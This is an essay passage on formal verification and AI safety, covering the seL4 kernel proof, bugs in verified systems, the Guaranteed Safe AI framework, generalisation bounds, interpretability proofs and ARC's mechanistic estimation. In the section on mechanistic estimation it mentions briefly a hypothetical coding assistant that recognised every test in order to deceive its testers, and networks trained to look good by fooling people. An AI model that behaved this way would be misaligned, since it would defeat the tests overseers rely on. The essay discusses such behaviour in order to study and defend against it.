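The other problem is that the machine can store only a limited range of whole numbers, typically −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647 on a 32-bit computer. The lowest number has no positive counterpart, so negating it usually gives the same negative number. The proof is valid, but it applies to the computer only if the computer's numbers behave like whole numbers, which they don't in one case out of about 4.3 billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.02% chance of hitting that case.

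### A verified kernel

A kernel is the core program of an operating system. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues described what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel behaves exactly as specified.

The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification gives the effect of each request a program can make. The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is the program that people run. They then proved that each description is faithful to the one before it. Suppose the C code is in state s, which matches state σ of the specification. The proof shows that whenever the code can move from s to s′, the specification allows a move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′. So if the two start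 in matching states, every state the code reaches will match one that the specification allows.

In the model, programs running on the kernel can do anything within their power, so the proof covers buggy and malicious programs as well as ordinary ones. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or enters an infinite loop, and an attacker like the one that beat KataGo gains nothing by steering it towards strange inputs.

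The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the verified part at 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or roughly 3,500 printed pages. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the total to around 500,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it took about 20, although nine of those were spent on reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six person-years.

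Before the team began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, and many were serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison overstates the advantage of proof a little, because the earlier use was not a systematic attempt to find bugs.

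Changing a verified program can take a lot of work. Adding one feature to a verified kernel changed less than 5% of the code, but verifying the kernel again took about a person-year because some facts that many other parts of the proof relied on were no longer true.

### What the kernel proof assumes

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, which turns C into machine instructions, worked correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later described a proof that also covers the machine instructions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. These include the correctness of about 340 lines of hand-written low-level code on one type of processor, of about 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and of the handling of the processor's memory caches. The hardware must also behave as modelled, and devices that can write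 directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel.

A separate proof shows that the kernel does not leak secrets, but it falsely assumes that the model contains every route by which information could travel. The model leaves out timing, so a program might learn something about a secret from how long an operation takes. The proof is still correct about the routes in the model. Layzell's evolved radio likewise used a route nobody had thought to include.

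The seL4 project argues that its assumptions are an advantage, because a reviewer can examine a short list of them instead of thousands of lines of code. This seems right for a kernel, where most of the list concerns the processor and a few pieces of code. The project also accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain, and that people have to check those by other means.

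### Bugs in verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data consistent across several computers, which is hard to program correctly. The team read the code, tested it, and found 16 bugs.

| Part of the system | Bugs | Example |
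|---|---|---|
| The verified protocols | 0 | None found |
| Unverified code linking them to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected each read from the network to return a whole request, and could crash when it got part of one |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |

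The team found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, which is impressive because it spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for them. Many of the known bugs it examined in mature unverified systems were in their protocols. The proofs seem to have worked as intended, but nine of the 11 bugs in the linking code could still crash or hang a server.

In Chapar, for example, the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the linking code sent updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicated update could overwrite newer data with older data, and a user could then see the reply to a message but not the message itself. The proof was still correct, because it covered only networks that behaved as assumed.

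A specification can omit something important, as IronFleet's did. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, so IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and ignored them, but the specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the check, and the altered program still passed verification, even though a counter running on it could now count the same request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include this guarantee, though other programmers might well have relied on it.

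Three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample, and the study could have missed other bugs. Still, the results suggest where to aim tests once a proof is finished. The faulty parts typically contained only a few hundred lines of code, and the team's automated toolkit for testing them detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Why no program can check every program

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that nobody can build a checker that takes in any program and correctly reports whether it is safe. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, as opposed to how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

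The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program is safe if it never sends a certain forbidden message, and suppose a checker can always tell whether a program is safe. Take any program P that has no way to send messages, and write a new program that runs P and then sends the forbidden message. The new program is safe exactly when P never stops, so the checker could tell whether any such P stops, which Turing showed is impossible. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour, with a suitable program in place of the forbidden message.

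The theorem rules out only a checker that always gives the right answer about every program. A checker may still answer "don't know", and people can still prove safety properties of a particular program. Klein and colleagues proved that every request to the seL4 kernel finishes, although no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program finishes. They had designed the kernel with the proof in mind, for example by running it with interrupts mostly disabled and avoiding features of C that make a program's next step hard to predict.

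Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because a computer only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. A cautious user could refuse to run any program that comes without a proof of safety. This would exclude some safe programs, but it would not require solving the halting problem.

Trained neural networks are hard to prove things about because nobody designed their inner steps to make a proof easy. Rice's theorem isn't the obstacle, since a network of fixed size is a finite calculation. Researchers have so far proved useful properties mainly of small networks.

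### Guarantees about the world

The seL4 specification describes what happens inside a computer. The worry about a smarter-than-human system is what it will do to the world, so a useful guarantee would need a specification that covers the world too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework with three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of anything the AI system might output.
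- A safety specification states which of those results are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the sensors, the weather, and how other drivers and pedestrians might behave. The specification would be a rulebook for driving. While the car was on the road, monitors would check that the model's assumptions still held, and hand control to a backup system if they didn't.

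Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that people have proved consistent with the laws of physics. Ordinary tests count as weak verifiers. A strong one gives a limit on the probability of failure or a proof that failure is impossible. The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a system that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least

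(1 − ε)^n

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million steps.

Under the framework, the verifier can check what the AI system proposes to do without anyone having to understand the network that proposed it. In effect, the framework proposes building an independent check for the plans of a very capable system, of the kind that already exists for solutions to linear programs.

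### Can anyone model enough of the world?

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the framework, names an essay by Andrew Dickson and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the most substantive criticisms of it. Dickson mainly argues that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. For example, engineers used formal tools to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This gave them assurance about the software's logic but did not guarantee that the landing would succeed.

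One proposed use of the framework is a DNA synthesis machine with a proven limit on the risk of harmful applications. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus would affect a person would require simulating the virus and the body together, perhaps over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a person would also require detailed measurements of a body, and a map of one cubic millimetre of brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a finished proof, a buyer would have trouble confirming that the physical machine matched the one the proof described.

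Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about biology in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying such a model would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for working on AI safety. He thinks people who restricted themselves to verified tools would lose out to people who used generally capable AI.

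Defenders reply that the critics are attacking a stronger claim than the one they make. Martinez Suñe objects to Dickson's description of the approach as a search for a 0% failure rate. The specification may involve probabilities of harm, and the guarantee may be a limit on the risk. A world model can also be deliberately pessimistic. It can list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the system must then be safe in every case.

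This reply works well where pessimism does little to reduce a system's usefulness. A synthesis machine that refuses a fixed list of known pathogens needs no model of the human body, and Dalrymple and colleagues include a similar machine among their easier near-term examples. But the list doesn't cover new viruses. The machine could guard against those too by refusing everything that experts have not approved, but this would make it much less useful for research. Human reactions raise the same problem. A commenter on Ammann's post asks how anyone could describe human psychology so that the description is certain to include every reaction people might have. If the description allows people to respond to a message in almost any way, hardly any message will count as safe.

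Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate models of the world must be possible. This is a good argument that such models can exist, perhaps inside the AI system, but a weaker one that people could audit them. A guarantee also has to cover every plan the system might choose, whereas a dangerous system needs to predict the results of only one plan that works.

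Their other reply is that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and probably the best reason to pursue the approach even for problems where a full guarantee is unachievable. But someone can read an explicit assumption about human behaviour and still have no idea whether it holds, whereas engineers know how to check most of the assumptions behind seL4.

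The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked when the framework appeared, supports this research through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme aims to have AI systems help people build world models and specifications and produce the proofs. When critics complained in early 2025 that the research had produced no results yet, one supporter answered that the paper was less than a year old and that several researchers meant to clarify the concepts first and wait for AI to get better at proofs. By October 2026 AI had become much better at proofs, but no leading developer had announced a general-purpose model with a guarantee of this kind.

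### Proofs written by machines

In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

A Lean proof removes most of the need to trust the system that wrote it. The checker can be a few hundred lines of code, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people need to understand only those lines, not the proof. Having AI systems write proofs could therefore reduce the work people do to verify programs, which can be substantial. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about nine times as much work as the kernel itself. But AlphaProof's results are on contest problems, which are very small compared with a kernel, so they are only indirect evidence about how much work it would take to verify large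 programs.

The checker also confirms only the statement written in Lean. Somebody still has to make sure that this statement means the same as the original problem. For AlphaProof, people translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training AI systems to do this translation, and accepting a translation if the system can prove it and it helps to prove other results as the original would. This filter is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee a correct translation, because a mistranslation can make a theorem easier to prove. This happened on a small scale in Chapar, where one check could never fail because the surrounding code had already established the condition it tested.

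Making proofs easier to produce could still help people write specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise a draft specification or find cases where two drafts conflict. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that damages a program and tries to verify it again. If the damaged program passes, the specification may be missing something. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to reproduce the omission they had found by hand. Each attempt requires running the verifier, and often repairing the proof, so this search becomes more practical as proofs become easier to produce.

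A person still has to decide whether the damaged program does anything wrong. This is fairly easy for a counter that counts a request twice, but much harder for a plan that affects millions of people, and harder still if the specification refers to things like harm, which nobody knows how to define exactly. When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes easier to search for any program that meets the specification, including ones that meet it in a way nobody wanted. For example, a proof could have shown that Layzell's radio met the scoring rule, even though it was not the intended oscillator.

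### Proof without understanding

Soares and Fallenstein left verification to others and worked mostly on stating the intended problem, which verification takes as given. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not show that the specification describes what users expect. They add that the abstract specification is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and is simpler to reason about, so people have a better chance of finding mistakes in it.

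A proof comes closer to the other half of a formal understanding, an exact account of why the practical system should solve the problem. But it can establish that a program works without giving anyone a useful explanation. The seL4 team did gain an explanation, because most of its effort went into finding more than 150 facts that stay true however the kernel runs, such as which parts of memory can refer to which others. If a machine had written all 200,000 lines of the proof, people could have had the same assurance but learned much less about the kernel. They would then be less able to judge what might happen if one of the assumptions failed.

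Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 against delegating a crucial task to an AI system before people understand the task exactly. They thought that, because people know what ideal probabilistic reasoning is, a highly intelligent system might find better approximations to it. Asking the system to find "good ways to revise how confident you are", with no theory of probability to define "good", would be far more difficult. By this standard, proving a given theorem is an excellent task to delegate, because the statement is exact. A small program can reject an incorrect proof, though no such program can tell whether a specification matches what people meant.

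## Explaining a trained network without relying on samples

Programmers choose a neural network's architecture (how its parts connect) and a training method, but they don't write the steps the trained network follows. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until its outputs fit a set of examples. A large network has billions of weights. Shannon could explain why his heuristic gave a queen nine points, but nobody chose any particular weight for a reason, so people have to work out afterwards why the network does well.

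*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that infinitely many functions match any training set and differ elsewhere. Which of them a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies to learn some functions over others that come from its architecture, training method and similar choices.

### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Training selects a network because it fits the training examples, so a perfect score on them is much weaker evidence than the same score on fresh cases, and the 3/n bound does not apply. Generalisation bounds correct for the selection. Suppose training picks one function from a class of N after seeing n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

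error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

as long as the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. The term ln N is there because a larger class is more likely to contain a function that fits the examples by luck.

With 50,000 examples, a million possible functions and δ = 5%, the added term is 1.3 percentage points. But a network with 1.65 million weights, each stored in 32 bits, can represent so many functions that ln N is about 37 million. The added term is then about 1,900 percentage points. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the bound gives no information about the network's error rate.

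Statisticians measure a class by its capacity, roughly how well it can fit arbitrary labels, which is a finer measure than the number of its members. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain that low capacity provably leads to a small gap between training error and true error. A natural hope was that training could reach only a small part of what a network can represent, which would make its effective capacity low.

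### Training on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this hope on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They trained several networks as usual, then replaced every training label with a random one and trained them again. The random labels were unrelated to the pictures, so there was no pattern connecting them to learn.

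| Network | Weights | Training labels | Correct on training pictures | Correct on new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.8% |
| Inception (small version) | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.8% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | True | 100% | 76.1% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1.39 million | Random | 99.8% | 9.9% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new pictures. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels.

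Each pair of runs used the same network, training method and number of examples. A bound calculated only from those things must also hold for the run with random labels, where Inception's accuracy was 90 points lower on new pictures than on the training pictures. Such a bound therefore cannot explain why the drop was only 14 points with true labels. Regularisers (adjustments that discourage complicated solutions) did not explain it either, since Inception scored 89% on new pictures with the two that the team tried and 86% without them.

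### What later work has explained

Part of the answer is that the training method favors some perfect fits over others. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its only training example requires a + b = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit, including 5 and −3. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. If both weights start at zero, they rise together and stop at 1 and 1, the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Zhang and colleagues noted that gradient descent favors small weights in this way in linear models generally.

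The preference for simplicity also helps explain a pattern called double descent. As a model gets larger, its error on new cases first falls, then rises until the model is just large enough to fit every training example, then falls again. A larger class of models contains more perfect fits, so the simplest of them may be simpler than any in the smaller class.

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that an old kind of bound already covers such cases. Before seeing the data, one gives each function h a weight P(h), with the weights summing to at most 1, and replaces ln N in the textbook bound with ln(1/P(h)). Equal weights give the textbook bound again, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) notes. One can also give more weight to functions with short descriptions, as Solomonoff did. If the trained network compresses to a file of C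 bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then at most about C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

This bound does distinguish training on random labels from training on true ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes has to store about 166,000 bits, which makes the added term exceed 100%. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 5,000 bits, its added term would be 19 percentage points. Wilson reports that researchers have obtained informative bounds of this kind for language models with billions of weights, and he concludes that deep learning did not require rethinking generalisation.

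Sterkenburg and colleagues think there is still a gap in the newer explanations, according to which training finds simple individual functions and simple functions do well on new cases. They know of no theorem that supports the second claim. The classical theorems connect error to the capacity of a whole class of functions, without assuming that simple functions are more likely to be true. Simplicity here also depends on the choice of language, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure. A compression bound is informative only if the functions that fit the data compress well, which is an assumption about the task.

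Both sides seem to be right about different questions. Anyone who has trained a network can compress it, measure the file and get a valid bound without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound does not explain why the file is small.

Even a complete explanation of this kind would not address most of Soares and Fallenstein's concerns. The bounds apply to average error on cases from the training distribution, so they give little assurance about very rare failures or new kinds of cases. AISI also says the field lacks a concise theory that predicts what a given training run will produce. A more direct approach is to work out what the weights of one trained network do.

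### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used it to prove how accurate a network is without running it on every input. They trained 151 networks to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

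Each network was a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides its attention among the parts of its input, and each part's share determines how much it affects the output. The team examined the weights and found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. With the input 50, 47, 12 and 3, the 50 gets about 41 times as much attention as the 47, and almost none goes to the rest. The network then copies whatever it attended to. This one-sentence explanation applies to all 151 networks.

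The simplest proof of accuracy runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, without using the explanation. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. To show that the network is right about 50, 47, 12 and 3, we only need to check simpler inputs that contain 50 (the largest number), 3 (the last) and at most one of 47 and 12. This reduces the number of cases from 64⁴ to on the order of 64³. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group all the numbers much smaller than the largest and assume the worst case among them.

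| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the structure of attention | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use what the network learned about size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Understanding the network made the proofs shorter but the guarantees weaker, because the explanation is not quite accurate and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. The strength of the guarantee can therefore be used to grade an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

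Small unexplained errors are also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Suppose 10,000 parts of a calculation each contribute an unexplained error of +1 or −1. If the errors are unrelated, their total will typically be about 100, but a proof that includes no information about how they combine has to allow for 10,000. Gross and colleagues met this problem inside a single layer. The attention pattern comes from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers), and a simple approximation to the final product works well. When they approximated the matrices separately and assumed the worst case for how the errors combined, the guarantee became worthless, although the actual error was small. They suspect there is often no short explanation for why such errors mostly cancel.

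They chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could try every case. They acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks. One remedy they suggest is to assume something typical about the unexplained parts instead of the worst, though the result would no longer be a proof. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their work, is pursuing this idea.

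### Never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network will do something catastrophic, even if it has never done so in a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's view of the programme, describes the plan as of 2026. People would monitor training to detect structure as it forms in the weights, and turn this structure into advice for an estimator, a program that calculates how likely the network is to fail catastrophically. They would then train the network to make that estimate as small as possible.

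The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which for ARC means that it never relies on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour. It must therefore estimate a program's behaviour from the program's inner structure. For example, it can't infer that a network has a low average error rate from a low error rate on 100 random inputs. The rule also covers a network's parts, so the estimator can't infer that two neurons (the network's simple calculating units) are usually active together from 100 inputs on which they are.

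Explaining a network without relying on samples guards against systems that deceive their testers, like Kovařík and colleagues' imaginary coding assistant, which recognised every test. An estimate calculated from a system's weights does not depend on how the system behaves while somebody is watching. Ruling out ordinary statistical reasoning does seem excessive for a random sample of a well-behaved quantity.

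*Competing with sampling* (Alignment Research Center, 2025) introduces the matching sampling principle in response to the worry that giving up sampling means giving up accuracy. In its average-case form, the principle states that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as random sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture.

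This is a conjecture, based on the intuition that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. ARC extends it to trained networks if the estimator also gets a record of the training. The extended conjecture would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules and the strengths and weaknesses of each program's strategy.

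### Integers with an even number of prime factors

The same researcher illustrates the rule by asking what share of the integers from 1 to 2^30 (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 has an even number (two), and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has an odd number (three). Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and let S be the average of λ over all 2^30 integers. The share is then (1 + S)/2.

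Suppose someone factorises m = 1,000 randomly chosen integers and finds 515 even cases and 485 odd ones, so that the values of λ add up to 30. The two methods use this total differently:

- Sampling divides it by m. This gives S = 30/1,000 = 0.03 and a share of 51.5%.
- The mechanistic estimate divides it by 2^30. This gives S of about 0.00000003 and a share of 50.0000014%.

Sampling assumes that the billion unchecked integers resemble the thousand checked ones. The mechanistic method starts by assuming that even and odd cases are equally common and that the value for one integer gives no information about the value for another. Checking an integer therefore corrects only that integer's tiny part of the average.

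Mathematicians have proved that the two cases are equally common in the long run. No one has proved the assumption that the values are unrelated, though it would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture. The true share is very close to a half, so the mechanistic estimate is better here.

The estimator can also do much worse than sampling. Suppose it had to estimate the share of integers not divisible by 3, and again started from a half. After 1,000 checks its answer would still be about 50%, while sampling would have come close to the correct 67%. ARC would reply that the estimator lacked the advice that every third integer is divisible by 3. Under its no-coincidence principle, whenever a simple estimate goes badly wrong, there is a structural reason that someone could in theory give to the estimator. Everyone knows the reason in the case of divisibility, but it is much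 harder to believe that people will always find the reason inside a trained network.

### Passing statistics from layer to layer

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. In an MLP, each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of one such network to estimate its average output over random inputs.

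Suppose a neuron has two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and its weights are 0.6 and 0.8. The weighted sum of its inputs also follows a bell curve with mean 0, and the variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. We can then calculate that the average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, without running the neuron on any inputs.

The next layer is harder because the outputs of the first no longer follow a bell curve. The method therefore tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, and second-order ones describe how much the values vary and how they vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve. At each layer, the method calculates the new cumulants from the old ones and the weights. It ignores nearly all cumulants above some order K because their effects are usually small in a wide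 random network.

For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K. For a small enough target squared error ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of the method takes time proportional to n/ε². Wu and colleagues proved these results for polynomial activation functions, which do not include ReLU. They then tested the method on ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer, using around 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages.

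| Hidden layers | Performance against sampling with the same computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

Deeper networks are harder to estimate accurately because errors build up from layer to layer. For a network with L hidden layers of width n, Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)^K, so at K = 4 doubling the depth could multiply the squared error by 16. Widening the network would reduce the error, but nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as depth keeps growing.

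The experiment most relevant to safety concerned rare events, in which a value near the end of the network exceeded a threshold. The team gave their mechanistic method about as much computation as running 5,695 samples. If none of those samples contained the event, the 3/n bound would still allow a probability of 0.05%. The method's estimates were typically within 30% of the true probability when it was about two in a million. They were more accurate than every alternative the team tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million.

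Jones and colleagues extrapolated the probability from measured cases. Wu and colleagues derive it from the weights, so their method can find an event even when no sample came near it. However, the method works only on untrained networks.

### What the programme lacks

Trained networks are the largest gap, because training produces structure that random weights don't have. In Wu and colleagues' one training experiment, a small network learned to imitate a random one, and their method did slightly worse than ordinary training. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC's post about the result, suggests finding a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have been drawn at random. An estimator could then treat the trained network as a typical draw from that distribution.

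Nobody has yet made this work. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and one of its researchers writes that continued failure would be a huge red flag. According to 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo*, ARC has published a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, and the largest that its team more or less fully understands has 32. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve the methods for random networks, calls extending them to trained networks "remarkably hard".

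Recovering the structure from a finished network may even be impossible. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If training could hide structure in the same way, no efficient analysis of the final weights would recover it. ARC therefore wants to record each piece of structure as training creates it.

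Real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, are another problem because they do not follow a bell curve, and nobody can deduce from first principles how many are about homework. ARC accepts that people have to learn such facts from samples. It justifies this exception by arguing that training has optimised the network to look good to people, possibly by fooling them, while nothing has optimised the world in this way. This is reasonable as long as nobody tampers with the data. But if the estimator models the inputs only roughly, it could miss the unusual ones on which a network fails.

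ARC also has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The rule about unseen behaviour gives the idea but does not settle every case. For instance, the estimator for the integers may choose at random which integers to check and still count as mechanistic. *Low probability estimation*, a page about a talk on ARC's work, suggests that the matching sampling principle could lead to a formal definition. Until there is one, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general.

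Finally, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) would need a mathematically defined function for the estimator to estimate, one that scores a network's outputs, or the resulting states of the world, by how good they are. Defining it means stating what the system is meant to do, which the ARC researcher considers the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours a system that helps users according to their present preferences and defers to their later judgment on hard questions. Somebody would still have to distinguish making the world better from making the user think it is better.

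### Whether an estimate counts as knowing why

A person can understand and check the explanation of the largest-number networks, but ARC does not expect this to be true for large networks. *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to read it. The aim is "full, algorithmic understanding", whereas most interpretability research aims to give humans a partial understanding.

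One can argue that a reliable estimate derived from the weights is enough. It would be a better reason to trust a system than a long run of clean tests. It would also be more useful in one way than a machine-written proof that nobody understands, because people could recalculate it for the new distribution of inputs if the system's circumstances changed.

But the estimate is only as reliable as the estimator. For random networks, people have reason to trust it because Wu and colleagues proved that the error is small on average and checked the results against billions of samples. If an estimator put a trained network's chance of causing a catastrophe at one in a trillion, no feasible sample could confirm that number. People would have to rely on an argument that the estimator had been given every important piece of structure. If one were missing, the output might not show it. In the example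 about divisibility by 3, the estimator would just output 50%.

Training the network to lower the estimate makes this worse. A search for networks with low estimates can find safe ones, but it can also find networks the estimator misjudges, much as Layzell's search found the radios. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate during such training, and nobody has built one for a trained network of any size.

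The result for random networks is an error bound, one of the four kinds of answer that chess and linear programming illustrate, but it holds only on average over those networks. A trained network is not drawn at random from them, so the bound does not apply to it. If ARC found a bound that did, people could know exactly why to trust the estimate and still be unable to say how the network works. That would probably satisfy Soares and Fallenstein's demand for an account of why the practical system should work, since they never required the account to be short or easy to picture. People would still need to understand the estimator and to have specified correctly what counts as a catastrophe.

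## Trusting a system whose actions cannot be foreseen

Deep Blue's programmers could read every line of its code, but they could not predict its moves. Anyone who could predict them all could have played just as well by making the same moves, and none of the programmers could have beaten Garry Kasparov, the world champion. They still had good reason to expect the program to play winning chess.

### Knowing the outcome without the moves

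In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky contrast this with ordinary engineering. The designer of a toaster pictures bread next to a heating element. Cloth put in the toaster may catch fire, because the designer never pictured it there. The designers of a nuclear reactor picture valves failing and make sure those failures do no great harm.

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have used a dictionary of moves like the one Shannon considered. It would have been far too large, and if they had filled it in themselves, its moves would have been no better than their own. They instead had justified confidence in a "non-local" property of the program, which was that its moves tended to lead to positions that the rules count as wins. A local property concerns what the program does in a particular position, such as how it answers an attack on its king.

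In Nim, the whole argument for such confidence fits in a paragraph. A position is balanced if, when the pile sizes are written in binary, every column has an even number of ones. Suppose a program restores balance whenever it can.

- Any move from a balanced position upsets the balance, because it changes the digits of exactly one pile.
- From an unbalanced position, some move always restores it. Take the leftmost column with an odd count, pick a pile with a one in that column, and flip that pile's digits in every odd column. The result is a smaller number, so the move is legal.
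- The empty table is balanced. If the program starts from an unbalanced position, its opponent always leaves an unbalanced one, so the opponent can never take the last match.

The program must therefore win. The proof holds against every opponent, even in a game with a million piles, and nobody had to work out the moves in advance.

Deep Blue's programmers had a weaker argument of the same kind. They knew that the program used minimax to search part of the game tree for high-scoring positions, and that high scores tended to go with winning. The entry *Vingean reflection* describes their conclusion as a well-justified but abstract belief that Deep Blue was "trying to win". That belief was not enough to predict the result. An earlier version that was also trying to win lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996, and the 1997 version beat him only 3½–2½. The programmers could expect from the design that its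 moves would push towards a win, but they needed practice games to learn how strong those moves were.

A general AI system would act in many kinds of situations, including some no human has encountered. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think no list of good actions could cover them all. Humans, likewise, reached the Moon although none of their ancestors had faced a vacuum, and no compact description covers everything they do to feed themselves. A specification of safe behaviour would therefore have to refer to consequences, for example by requiring actions that do not harm humans. A system can meet such a specification only if it works out the consequences of its actions.

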